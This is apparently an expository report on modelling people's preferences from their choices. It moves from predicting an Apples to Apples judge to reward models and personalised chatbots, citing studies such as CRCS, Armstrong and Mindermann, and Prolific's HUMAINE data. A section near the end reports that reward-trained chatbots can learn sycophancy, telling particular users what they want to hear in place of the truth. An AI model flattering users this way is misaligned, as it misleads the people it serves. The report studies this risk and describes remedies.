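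The judge combines its overall impression of each option with comparisons of their features to estimate each option's utility, then picks the option with the highest estimate. Suppose A and B seem about equally good overall. B beats the decoy, D, on both features, while A beats D on one and loses on the other. This is evidence that B is better than A, so the judge's estimate of B goes up. Taking the decoy into account is sensible because the judge's overall impressions are so unreliable.

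Inferring a judge's utilities from its picks is harder, because the judge's impressions are hidden. The modeller would have to average over every impression the judge might have had, and work out what the judge would have concluded from each one. De Peuter and colleagues made this practical by training two neural networks on simulated judges. The first predicts the judge's utility estimates from its impressions. The second, which they call the Computationally Rational Choice Surrogate (CRCS), predicts the probability of each pick directly from the options, the judge's weights and the amount of noise. The modeller then uses the CRCS as a choice model in place of the logit formula.

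They compared CRCS with the logit model and two variants of it. One variant considers only the features that differ most across the slate. The other, the Linear Context Logit, lets the average features of the slate shift the judge's weights. The researchers also added that shift to CRCS to make a combined version, LC-CRCS. The table shows how badly each model predicted choices it had not trained on, measured by the negative log-likelihood, so lower is better:

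| Choices | Logit | Linear Context Logit | CRCS | LC-CRCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Two voting districts | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Six cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Three rental properties | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

The variant that considers only some features did no better than the logit model. LC-CRCS improved on the logit model by 4% to 6% on three datasets and by less than 1% on cars, where the Linear Context Logit did best. De Peuter and colleagues suspect that they had too few sets of cars to train the networks well.

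These gains in prediction are modest, but the gain in recovering people's preferences was larger. In the voting-district study, people chose which of two districts looked more compact, and small groups separately ranked six larger sets of districts. The researchers ranked the same sets using the utilities inferred from the choices, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. CRCS scored 0.62, LC-CRCS 0.53, the Linear Context Logit 0.29 and the ordinary logit model 0.16. Six sets is a small sample, and the result depended on choosing sensible priors for the noise in CRCS. Still, it suggests that two models can predict choices about equally well yet infer very different preferences.

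CRCS also learned quickly. In a simulation based on the recorded answers of 75 people in the rental study, each model selected up to 25 questions per person. From the first question on, both versions of CRCS predicted the person's other choices better than the rival models did. The researchers then simulated designers of car crash structures and drainage networks, and the program made good recommendations after about ten questions. But the simulated designers chose according to CRCS itself, so this test doesn't show how well CRCS fits real designers.

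A card player would have to train CRCS separately for each slate size and would still need to choose the features. Later models take other approaches. *DeepHalo* (2026), a neural choice model, gives each option a base utility and adds a term for each combination of other options present. A decoy effect appears as a positive term for the option that beats the decoy. With four cards, each card has eight terms, including its base utility, so a modeller with few picks needs strict limits on which terms to include. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) aims both to predict people's choices and to learn the rules of thumb they use to decide.

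### A judge who picks against their own preferences

CRCS can separate a judge's preferences from their errors only because it assumes a particular account of how judges decide. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the modeller has to assume something of this kind. The paper divides an agent into a *reward*, which is what the agent wants, and a *planner*, which turns the reward into actions. The planner includes all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes, and an observer sees only the actions it produces.

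Here are three judges facing the usual slate, where B is the funniest card:

| Judge | Utility of A, B, C | How the judge picks | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, likes funny cards | 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 | highest utility | B |
| Perverse, dislikes funny cards | −0.1, −0.8, −0.2 | lowest utility | B |
| Indifferent | 0, 0, 0 | funniest card, out of habit | B |

All three would pick the same card from every possible slate. The more general theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward and just prescribe the behaviour.

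Observing more choices doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every situation. Suppose a modeller starts out 99% sure that the judge is rational, with the other 1% on the judge being perverse. After a thousand picks, those probabilities are still 99% and 1%, because each pick is as likely from one judge as from the other.

This ambiguity matters when the modeller acts on the judge's behalf. Drawing on work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the modeller does, it would be a bad decision under some reward that fits the judge's behaviour. The modeller's loss, compared with the best it could have done, would be at least half the largest loss possible.

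### Why simplicity doesn't help

The perverse judge seems like a needlessly complicated explanation, and scientists usually deal with such explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Their argument has four steps:

1. Any explanation has to reproduce the agent's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone.
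2. "Wants nothing and behaves like this" adds almost nothing to that program, so it is among the shortest explanations.
3. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner costs a few symbols, so the perverse judge is about as simple as the rational one.
4. A realistic explanation has to state which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is, so it is longer than the explanation in step 2.

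The example for the last step is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. In one experiment the number came from people's social security numbers, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to specify how much of each price was due to anchoring, which the prices alone don't show.

Steps 2 and 3 hold for any programming language that can express operations such as negation briefly. Someone could design a language that expresses the true explanation as a single symbol, but only if they already knew that explanation. Measuring simplicity by running time as well as program length doesn't single out the true explanation either. Step 4 is a conjecture, which the paper supports with informal arguments, including that people disagree about what is rational. Even if step 4 is wrong, step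 3 still leaves two explanations of nearly the same length with opposite preferences.

### Adding assumptions or other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann's own answer is to add what they call *normative assumptions* about what people want or how rational they are, which can't be learned from observation alone. They point out that people judge each other's motives all the time and often agree, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

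The weak assumption that judges pick cards they like more often than cards they dislike is enough to rule out the perverse judge and conclude that this judge likes jokes. The logit model makes this assumption. But it doesn't settle whether every pattern in a judge's choices reflects a preference or a bias. Suppose the last card the judge reads aloud wins unusually often. Most people would call that a bias, because the order of reading has nothing to do with the cards. If cards about the judge's home town win unusually often, that could be a real preference, or familiarity could be distorting the judge's view of how well the card fits. The modeller has to decide which it is, and reasonable people could disagree.

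The modeller can also look for evidence other than choices. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game, holding a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. She may want his money and have worked out that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the winning pair. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same action. Someone who could inspect Alice's decision procedure would see whether she calls when she thinks her chance of winning is above one half or below it.

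This answer works better for artificial judges than for human ones, because a modeller can sometimes inspect a program. Even then, the modeller has to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents the chance of winning. With a human judge, a player can watch for laughter, but has to assume that people laugh at things they enjoy. That is another normative assumption, but most players would accept it more readily than an assumption about how judges make mistakes.

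Finally, a modeller who only wants to predict picks may not need to know the true preferences. The rational and perverse judges pick the same card from every slate, so a player who confuses them loses no points. This is the most useful reply for a card player, and I think it is decisive for predicting the same judge under the same conditions. It fails if the player wants to buy the judge a gift, because a joke book would please the rational judge and annoy the perverse one. It also fails if the judge's way of choosing changes, because a perverse judge who stopped choosing against their own preferences would start picking the least funny card.

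Lazzati and Metelli (2025) turn this reply into a calculation in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Their framework measures how much worse a particular use of the inferred reward can turn out because several rewards fit the evidence. The modeller then chooses the action whose worst result across those rewards is best. Confusing the two judges does no harm when the modeller is predicting the next card, but a cautious modeller buying a present would choose something that isn't meant to be funny.

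### When the error model is wrong

A modeller's conclusions about a judge's preferences depend on its assumptions about how the judge makes mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if the modeller assumes only that the agent's average loss from acting suboptimally shrinks towards zero as the agent learns, it can infer the agent's favourite action in each state but, in general, nothing else. If the modeller assumes that the agent follows the logit formula, it can estimate the whole reward.

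Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested what happens when the formula is wrong. They simulated people with known rewards and various biases, such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. A modeller who treated these people as noisily rational often ended up with worse beliefs about their rewards than it had started with. In one example, a short-sighted walker heads for a small nearby reward because the walker can't see as far as a larger one. The modeller concludes that the walker values the small reward nearly as much as the large one.

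In many cases, a modeller who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still inferred preferences better than one who assumed noisy rationality. A bias that the modeller understood often made preferences easier to infer. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned far ahead merged into the same gap whatever the reward, so the modeller learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake when the reward for speed was high enough, so the modeller learned a good deal about what the driver wanted.

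Researchers disagree about how worrying small errors in the model are. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a tiny error can lead to a very large mistake about the reward, but their example changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the modeller observed. They also prove a reassuring result. If the choice probabilities satisfy a condition called strong log-concavity, then

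expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person,

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Roughly, it requires that as a reward grows, an action that has become less attractive never becomes more attractive again. Many natural biases seem to satisfy it, though the paper gives a simple navigation problem that doesn't.

In one test, ten people played a game called Lunar Lander, and the modeller had to infer where each player was trying to land. The players tended to crash early because they misjudged gravity. The modeller's estimate of the intended landing site steadily improved as the researchers moved its assumptions from near-perfect play towards the way these people actually played. The test favoured the theory because every step moved the model directly towards the truth, whereas a real modeller might correct one mistake about people and introduce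 another.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a much more pessimistic result in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*: for a wide class of models, including the logit model, arbitrarily small errors in the predicted behaviour can produce very large errors in the reward. Suppose two cards differ by 0.5 in humour. A judge with a humour weight of 0.05 picks the funnier card 50.6% of the time, and a judge with a weight of −0.05 picks it 49.4% of the time. An error of about one percentage point is therefore enough to confuse a judge who likes jokes with one who dislikes them.

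Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a large error. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between the weights, which is only 0.1 here. Skalse and Abate first scale the rewards to the same size, which makes the two judges opposites. Their measure is the right one if a powerful agent will pursue the inferred reward as far as it can, because a small weight with the wrong sign would then send it in the wrong direction. A card player doesn't need to worry about that error when the judge hardly cares about jokes.

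Skalse and Abate also show that a slightly wrong discount factor, or slightly wrong beliefs about the consequences of actions, can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. Those results apply to sequences of actions, such as walks and negotiations, not to single picks. Misjudging how consistently the judge chooses is much less serious. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that assuming the wrong noise level in the logit model leaves the inferred order of preference intact.

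Another way to reduce the error is to train people to choose more as the model assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments in which teaching people a particular model of preference moved their stated preferences towards it. This may suit a company that pays people to compare chatbot answers, but a card player can hardly ask the judge to choose more predictably.

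### A judge who misreads a card

A pick also depends on what the judge believes. Suppose the adjective is "Delicious", the slate includes "Pizza" and "Deserts", and the judge picks "Deserts" after misreading it as "Desserts". A modeller who goes by the printed words records that this judge prefers deserts to pizza, and may play "The Sahara" next time. The pick came from a liking for desserts and a false belief about the card, but a judge who read the card correctly and enjoyed the absurdity could have made the same pick.

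The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks this kind of problem undermines revealed preference as a theory of what preferences are. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), he argues that economists should abandon the notion because it is unclear. He says its defenders were right to want testable theories but wrong to infer that economics must avoid mentioning unobservable mental states. The modeller could correct the record to "desserts over pizza", but that describes the card as the judge saw it, and the pick alone doesn't show how the judge saw it.

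Amartya Sen criticised the approach in 1973 in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* explains his objection that saying a choice reveals a preference presupposes something inside the person to reveal. Whether the choice does reveal it is then a factual question, and it may not, for instance when someone is hiding what they want.

Some economists avoid the objection by giving up the claim about minds. Hausman (2012) quotes Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, for whom maximising utility and choosing are the same thing. On that view, "prefers deserts to pizza" just summarises what the judge did. The view is consistent, but the summary helps predict choices only while the judge's beliefs stay the same. Once someone points out the missing "s", the judge will probably pick the pizza. A modeller who records only picks will see this switch as a change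 of taste, but could have predicted it by also tracking the judge's beliefs.

Knowing a person's beliefs can also turn a puzzling choice into useful evidence of their preferences. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* describes someone who has just seen a coin land heads six times in a row. They choose a bet that gives them blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, they choose the reverse. If this person simply enjoys betting on a change, we learn nothing from the choices about which fruit they prefer. If they wrongly believe that a run of one side makes the other more likely, they are choosing blueberries for the outcome they expect, so they probably like blueberries more.

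When the modeller already knows what an agent wants, the agent's choices can reveal its beliefs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) considers an agent that wants to cure a patient and has two treatments, only one of which can work, depending on whether the patient has a hidden condition. An experimenter varies the probability of the condition and records the probability at which the agent switches treatment. If it switches at 25%, it must believe that the treatment for patients with the condition is three times as effective for them as the other treatment is for everyone else. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without knowing what the agent wants, the modeller can't determine its rewards, beliefs and discount factor together from behaviour alone.

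In Apples to Apples, players have an easier way to find out what the judge believes, because the judge reads the cards aloud. A player who hears "desserts" knows not to save "The Sahara" for the next round about food.

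## Predicting a judge from few observations

Suppose a new judge has made three picks. With seven players, each slate has six cards, so the modeller has at most 15 comparisons. A model that uses a word embedding for its features may have 300 weights to estimate, and many different sets of weights would reproduce all three picks but predict different fourth picks. The modeller therefore has to start from some idea of what judges are like in general.

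### Starting from other judges

The simplest assumption is that the judge likes what the modeller likes. Suppose that judges' humour weights vary around an average with variance v. Guessing the average for a new judge gives an expected squared error of v, while guessing the modeller's own weight gives 2v, because the modeller also differs from the average. The modeller's own taste is therefore a poor guide unless the players are more alike than strangers, as friends often are.

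Another approach is to sort judges into types, such as the literal judge and the humorous judge from the earlier example. The humorous judge was six times as likely to pick B from the usual slate. Three picks of B would multiply the odds by 6³ = 216, so a modeller who began at 50% would be 99.5% sure that the judge was the humorous type. The modeller learns this quickly because only two types are allowed, but then treats every humorous judge identically, including one who hates puns.

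A third approach is to keep separate weights for each judge but assume they lie near the population average. The fit then pulls each judge's weights towards that average, which is called *shrinkage*. Ridge regularisation pulls them towards zero instead, and weights of zero describe a judge who doesn't care about anything.

Suppose the humour weights of past judges average 2, with a standard deviation of 1. The new judge's three picks, taken alone, suggest a weight of 5, with a standard error of 2. The modeller weights each number by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance:

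(2 × 1 + 5 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 2.6

If more picks keep pointing to 5, the estimate moves towards it:

| Picks | Standard error | Share of the estimate that comes from the picks | Estimated humour weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 20% | 2.6 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 71% | 4.1 |
| 300 | 0.2 | 96% | 4.9 |

If two cards differ only by 0.5 in humour, the judge would pick the funnier one 92% of the time with a humour weight of 5, and 79% of the time with a weight of 2.6. The lower figure is the safer prediction after three picks. But if past judges had varied three times as much, the estimated weight after three picks would be 4.1, so the modeller needs to know how much judges differ as well as what they like on average.

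*Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses this approach to learn people's tastes in generated images. Each person's weights are a shared average plus a personal deviation, and a penalty keeps the deviation small unless the person's choices support a larger one. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) also updates a shared prior with each person's comparisons, but its prior gives every feature the same expected weight. Predictions for a new person therefore start from equal weights, which may be quite unlike the average person's.

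### Shared taste dimensions

Shrinkage still leaves 300 weights to estimate for each judge. Tastes tend to go together, though. If judges who pick "Harry Potter" also tend to pick "Dragons", the modeller can replace many separate weights with a single one for fantasy. In general, the utility of card i for judge j is

u = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Kφ_K,

where each φ is the card's score on a taste dimension that all judges share, and the w's are the judge's own weights. With six dimensions, the modeller has six numbers to estimate for a new judge.

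Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, learn the dimensions from data. They start with a table that has a row for each person and a column for each pair of chatbot answers. Each filled cell shows which answer that person preferred. Singular value decomposition, a standard method, finds a few patterns that approximately reproduce the table. Starting from these patterns, they adjust the dimensions and the personal weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In their tests, using more than six dimensions helped little when each person had made 40 choices.

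*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues) also found that a small number of interpretable features accounted for most of the predictable part of preferences in seven datasets. *FaST* (2025) fits personal weights to a list of such features. It uses the logit formula for choosing one answer from several, so it would work unchanged for a slate of cards.

The weights should be free to go negative. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) compared their method with LoRe, an earlier method whose weights can't be negative. On simulated people with conflicting tastes, LoRe with one dimension predicted 51% of choices, because it couldn't represent someone who dislikes what others like. The new method reached 89% with one dimension, and LoRe needed two to match it.

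Learning good dimensions requires many different people. If every past judge liked fantasy equally, the data would never show that judges can differ on it. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) makes this point formally, and Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, work out what it means for collecting data. Suppose m people each make n comparisons. The gap between a model's error on those comparisons and its error on the whole population depends mainly on

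(B + W/n) / m,

where B measures how much the error varies between people and W how much it varies within one person's comparisons. Asking each person more questions reduces only the second term. If B and W are equal, 1,000 people who each make one comparison give a value about a fiftieth of that from ten people who each make 100.

A single answer from each person can't distinguish a personal taste from a mistake. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers need repeated records from the same people to separate stable tastes, differences between people, and tastes that change over time. Modelling individuals therefore requires many people and at least several choices from each.

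### The reward model as an average judge

Companies that train chatbots have usually left out the personal weights and used pooled reward models, which give each answer a single score regardless of who made which comparison. According to Barreto and colleagues, this amounts to assuming a single user with the population's average preferences. The companies then train the chatbot further so that its answers score higher.

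Suppose 60% of people always prefer a short answer to a certain question and 40% always prefer a long one. The pooled model scores the short answer ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher, which predicts the overall vote perfectly. But a chatbot that maximises this score will give everyone the short answer, so 40% of people will always get the answer they don't prefer. If it gave short answers 60% of the time and long ones 40% of the time, both groups would sometimes get the answer they don't prefer, and the average rate of such answers would rise from 40% to 48%. A chatbot that knew which group each user belonged to could always give the answer that user prefers.

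The pooled score also doesn't show whether there is a problem. It would be the same if each person chose short answers 60% of the time, in which case giving everyone short answers would be the right policy.

Real disagreements are rarely this complete. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test built from individual users' stated needs, reward models given no information about the user still choose correctly 70% to 75% of the time, because many of those needs are common. *Personalized RewardBench* attributes the remaining gap of more than 20 percentage points to personal preferences. Some of that gap may be ordinary error, so it is better treated as an upper limit on what personal models could gain.

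### Fitting individuals

Personal models predict the preferences of simulated users well. Shenfeld and colleagues had a language model play 84 users, each with two traits, such as a liking for concise answers. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, their method beat a pooled model by 10% to 15% on a standard measure of how well a model separates preferred answers from rejected ones. A separate model for each user, with no shared dimensions, needed about 25 times as much data to perform as well as their method.

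Barreto and colleagues simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 features of a text, such as its length and its number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from a new user, their model predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. Its advantage over a pooled model grew as users disagreed more. Fitting personal weights to the internal features of a pooled model didn't help, which suggests training has to use information about who made each choice. Two general-purpose language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance with the same ten examples, though both are now old.

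*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) treats each user's position in a space of tastes as a *latent variable*, a hidden quantity with a probability distribution. Each comparison gives a rough estimate of the position and of its uncertainty, and the program combines these estimates using the precision weighting from the shrinkage example. For simulated users with very diverse tastes, the method predicted 95.3% of choices, compared with 90.4% for a pooled model.

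Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, combine scores from ten language models, each of which follows a rubric such as truthfulness or clarity. They call these models judges, but in this report's terms the scores are features and the judges are 14 simulated characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. The characters gave 2,000 ratings, about 140 each, rather than comparisons. A learned combination of the ten scores explained 58% of the variance in the ratings, and a plain average explained 50%. Both figures are for pooled predictions, since neither method used the identity of the character who gave each rating. Separate models for each character explained between 44% and 69%, above the pooled figure for some characters and below it for others. The average of all 14 characters' ratings was the easiest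 to predict, with about 70% of its variance explained.

Results with real people are much weaker. Most of the evidence comes from three collections of choices between chatbot answers: PRISM, with about 1,500 people from 75 countries; Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots; and Community Alignment, which covers five countries. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, have a language model guess why a person made each choice. The program keeps the guesses that help to predict the person's other choices and turns them into a short written profile. The table compares the best pooled model in each test with the best personal one. The researchers chose their data differently, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful:

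| Test | Data per person | Pooled | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, PRISM | 5.7 conversations on average | 60.1% | 61.8% |
| Ryan and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | median of 7 comparisons | 71.5% | 72.2% |
| Ryan and colleagues, PRISM | median of 22 comparisons | 64.3% | 64.0% |
| Eldagla and colleagues, Community Alignment | median of 225 comparisons | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| Eldagla and colleagues, 60 new people | 5 comparisons | 66.6% | 65.4% |
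| Eldagla and colleagues, the same 60 people | 50 comparisons | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Both differences in Ryan and colleagues' tests are within the margin of error. Their written profiles and examples helped more when a language model predicted choices without training on the dataset, raising its accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 57% to 62%. But the pooled model trained on thousands of other people's choices beat every earlier personal method they tested.

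The gain of 1.7 percentage points in Lee and colleagues' test may not all come from modelling the individual. Their method also gives less weight to uncertain comparisons during training, and without this weighting its accuracy on PRISM falls to 58.2%, below the pooled model's. Eldagla and colleagues tested the contribution of personal deviations directly by setting them all to zero after training. On Community Alignment, this changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

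A failure to find personal tastes could mean that the method can't detect them. To check, Eldagla and colleagues planted artificial tastes in the PRISM data, making half the people favour a certain quality and half oppose it. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with only 15 comparisons per person. Their method can therefore detect strong tastes that its features capture, but people may have weaker tastes or ones that the features miss. They also found that a formatting bug had inflated LoRe's published results. The released code formatted preferred answers as ordinary text but put rejected ones in brackets and quotation marks, so a model could tell them apart without learning any preferences. Fixing this cut LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to about 59%.

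After 15 comparisons each, the 28 volunteers in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment preferred personalised answers to GPT-4o's usual ones 67% of the time, which looks more encouraging. But they never saw answers personalised for somebody else, so the experiment can't show whether the program had learned their individual tastes or just made answers that most people like better.

Other people also cannot easily judge what a particular person would prefer. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that even trained annotators agreed only moderately about how well answers suited a user, and that reward models' scores correlated at only about 0.3 with human ratings.

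### Prolific's 66% ceiling

The largest study of the limits of prediction is HUMAINE, run by Prolific, a company that recruits people for research. Participants talk to two anonymous chatbots at once, then say which was better overall and on four aspects, such as communication style. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) covers 23,404 people in the United States and Britain and 119,890 judgments of 28 models, and comes with a public dataset. Its statistical model uses shrinkage for groups, giving each chatbot an overall score and an adjustment for each age group, ethnicity and political affiliation.

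A later report, Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, uses data from 116,536 conversations and 50,769 votes with a clear winner. Prolific tried to predict the winner from everything it could measure about each pair of conversations, including length, flattery and quality scores from a language model, but accuracy levelled off at about 66%. Having a language model read both conversations side by side added about one percentage point, even when it was also given the person's past reasoning. Sorting people into hidden preference types added nothing. A language model also proposed features after seeing people's choices, but these made predictions 1.4 points worse once it had to score them without being told the winner.

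Knowing who people were didn't help much either. In Prolific's report, the association between demographics and how people weigh the different aspects of an answer was only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The report's headline is that demographics explain about 1% of how people judge, but the detailed results give that figure for how much people write in optional comments. On PRISM, Ryan and colleagues also found little benefit from demographics. A language model predicted 54% of choices from a person's demographic details, compared with 58% from examples of their past choices.

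Petrova and colleagues nevertheless found that a chatbot's rank shifted by an average of 2.8 places between age groups. The two results are compatible. If 53% of older people and 47% of younger people prefer a certain chatbot, knowing someone's age barely helps predict their vote, but over thousands of votes the difference can move the chatbot several places. A card player is predicting one judge, so knowing the judge's age helps little.

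Prolific doesn't identify what makes up the missing 34%. Some of it may be noise, if people would choose differently on another day. Some may come from missing features, such as whether an answer suited the person's own situation. Tastes may also change over time, so that old choices predict new ones poorly.

Asking the same people to make the same comparisons twice would help separate these explanations, and Prolific plans to do so. If the whole shortfall were noise, people would repeat their choice only 55% to 66% of the time. The lower figure applies if every comparison is equally hard, and the higher if some are certain and the rest are coin flips. A repeat rate of 90% would mean that most of the shortfall is predictable in principle. Repeating the test after a day and again after a year would help show how much of the rest comes from changing taste.

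Prolific offers another argument for the ceiling. A single factor explains 65% of the variance in people's five ratings, and the company thinks the match with 66% is probably not a coincidence. This is weak evidence because the two percentages measure different things. Random guessing is 50% accurate, for example, but explains none of the variance.

The study did find that people tended to repeat their own pattern of deciding. In about 42% of all votes, the winner was better on nearly every aspect. In 41%, only some aspects favoured the winner and the rest were ties, and in 17% at least one aspect favoured the loser. People's past votes also helped to predict whether they would call a tie, but that is little help in Apples to Apples, where the judge has to pick a card.

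### Choosing informative questions

A modeller who can ask questions doesn't have to wait for useful comparisons to turn up. Shenfeld and colleagues' program keeps track of how much it has learned about each of a person's weights and asks about whatever it knows least. If the information about each weight is separate, the uncertainty about a pair of cards is

d₁²/h₁ + d₂²/h₂,

where d₁ and d₂ are the differences between the cards in association and humour, and h₁ and h₂ are the amounts of information about the two weights so far. A comparison between two equally likely cards adds d²/4 to each h.

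Suppose h₁ and h₂ both start at 0.5, and the judge has compared four pairs of cards that differed by 1 in humour and had the same association. If the two cards in each pair were equally likely to be chosen, each comparison adds 0.25 to h₂, which is now 0.5 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.5, while h₁ is still 0.5. Another pair like these has an uncertainty of 1/1.5 = 0.67. A pair that differs by 1 in association and not at all in humour has an uncertainty of 1/0.5 = 2, so the modeller should ask about the second pair.

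The program can also write the options itself, producing two answers at opposite ends of the dimension where its estimate of the judge's preferences is least certain. In tests with simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. HUMAINE uses a similar method for its pooled rankings, pairing chatbots whose contest has the most uncertain outcome.

### When pleasing people means flattering them

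A model of what people choose will also learn what flatters them. Prolific measured how flattery affects people's choices by having a language model score each conversation for sycophancy, meaning unearned praise and agreement. In otherwise even contests, a chatbot one standard deviation more sycophantic than its opponent won about 57% of the time. After Prolific adjusted for each chatbot's overall strength, the figure fell to 53%. Achieving the user's goal mattered more, at 56% on the same scale, and longer answers had no advantage.

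Training can magnify even an advantage of three percentage points. If a chatbot writes 20 equally useful answers and a reward model gives flattery any positive weight, the most flattering answer gets the highest score every time. A reward model that ignores the differences between chatbots would also overestimate that weight, by a factor of about 2.5 according to Prolific's figures. Prolific inferred this risk from votes and didn't train a chatbot to test it. It also found that newer chatbots were no more sycophantic than older ones.

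Personal models could make flattery worse. Ryan and colleagues warn that a chatbot may learn what a particular user most wants to hear and say that instead of the truth. A model pooled across users at least averages those who enjoy flattery with those who can't stand it.

One remedy is to model flattery as a separate feature, including it when predicting choices and leaving it out when deciding which answer to give. Prolific tried this with its rankings by removing the estimated effects of sycophancy, length and unfounded confidence. The adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the original, because the chatbots that rely most on flattery were already near the bottom. Removing flattery from a reward model requires a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, since we can't tell from choices alone whether enjoying praise is a bias or a preference.

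## Agents that play to a judge in word games

For a player with a model of the judge, the best choice is the card most likely to win, which depends on what the judge may prefer and what the other players may put down.

### Choosing a card

In the earlier example, one pick of B left the modeller 86% sure that the judge was humorous rather than literal. Suppose the next round gives the player two cards with the same scores as A and B, and the only rival plays a card like C. The player uses the logit formula to work out each card's chance of beating C with each type of judge, then averages the two chances, weighting them by the probability of each type:

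| Card played | Chance with a humorous judge | Chance with a literal judge | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (close, plain) | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| B (loose, funny) | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.82 |

The player should play B. A would still win about half the time, because C isn't funny either.

In a real game the rivals' cards are face down, so the player has to average over the slates that might turn up, which can change which card is best. Suppose the player is only 70% sure that the judge is humorous. Against C, B is still the better card, with a 77% chance of winning to A's 57%. But if five rivals have reached the same conclusion about the judge and all play cards like B, another joke has only a one in six (17%) chance of winning. A has an 18% chance, because it has little competition if the judge is literal. Against these rivals, the player should switch to A whenever the probability of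 a humorous judge is below about 0.73.

### A player built from word vectors

De Leon, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Interpolating Humour*, built a program that plays Apples to Apples and keeps a separate model of each opponent as a judge. It works like this:

1. Look up the word embeddings of the adjective and the noun. The program uses Word2Vec embeddings that Google trained on 100 billion words of news, with 300 numbers for each word.
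2. Multiply the two embeddings together, one dimension at a time. A product is positive when the two words have the same sign on that dimension.
3. For each judge and each dimension, fit a straight line that predicts the result from the product. The result is 1 for a winning card and −1 for a losing one. Each line has a slope m and an intercept b.
4. Score each card in hand by adding up m × product + b over all 300 dimensions, using the current judge's lines, and play the card with the highest score.

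Suppose that in one dimension the winning card's product is 0.2 and the three losing cards' products are 0.1, 0 and −0.1. The best-fitting line has a slope of 6 and an intercept of −0.8. In a later round, a card with a product of 0.15 gets 0.1 from this dimension, and a card with a product of −0.05 gets −1.1.

The intercept has no effect on play because it adds −0.8 to every card's score. The gap of 1.2 between these two cards comes entirely from the slope. The 300 slopes alone model the judge's preferences, as a weighted sum of features like those described earlier.

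At first the program stored only the winning cards. De Leon and colleagues then added the losing cards, reasoning that they contain just as much information about the judge, and the win rate rose significantly. This makes sense because every winning card has a result of 1, so an ordinary line fitted to winners alone is flat and can't show which products go with winning.

The method gives every losing card a −1, so a card that the judge loved but that lost to an even better one counts against its features as much as a hopeless card does. The logit model avoids this by comparing the winner with the cards it beat. The method also fits each dimension separately, so if two dimensions measure nearly the same thing, it counts that thing twice.

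### The games against random players

The learning agents also have to judge, so De Leon and colleagues gave them three kinds of taste. The Literalist has a slope of 1 on every dimension, which favours nouns close to the adjective in meaning. The Contrarian has a slope of −1 on every dimension, which favours nouns far from the adjective in meaning. For the Comedian, the researchers fitted slopes to 30 pairings they found funny and 30 they didn't. For example, they found "disgusting" funny when paired with "my high school prom" but not with "nosebleeds".

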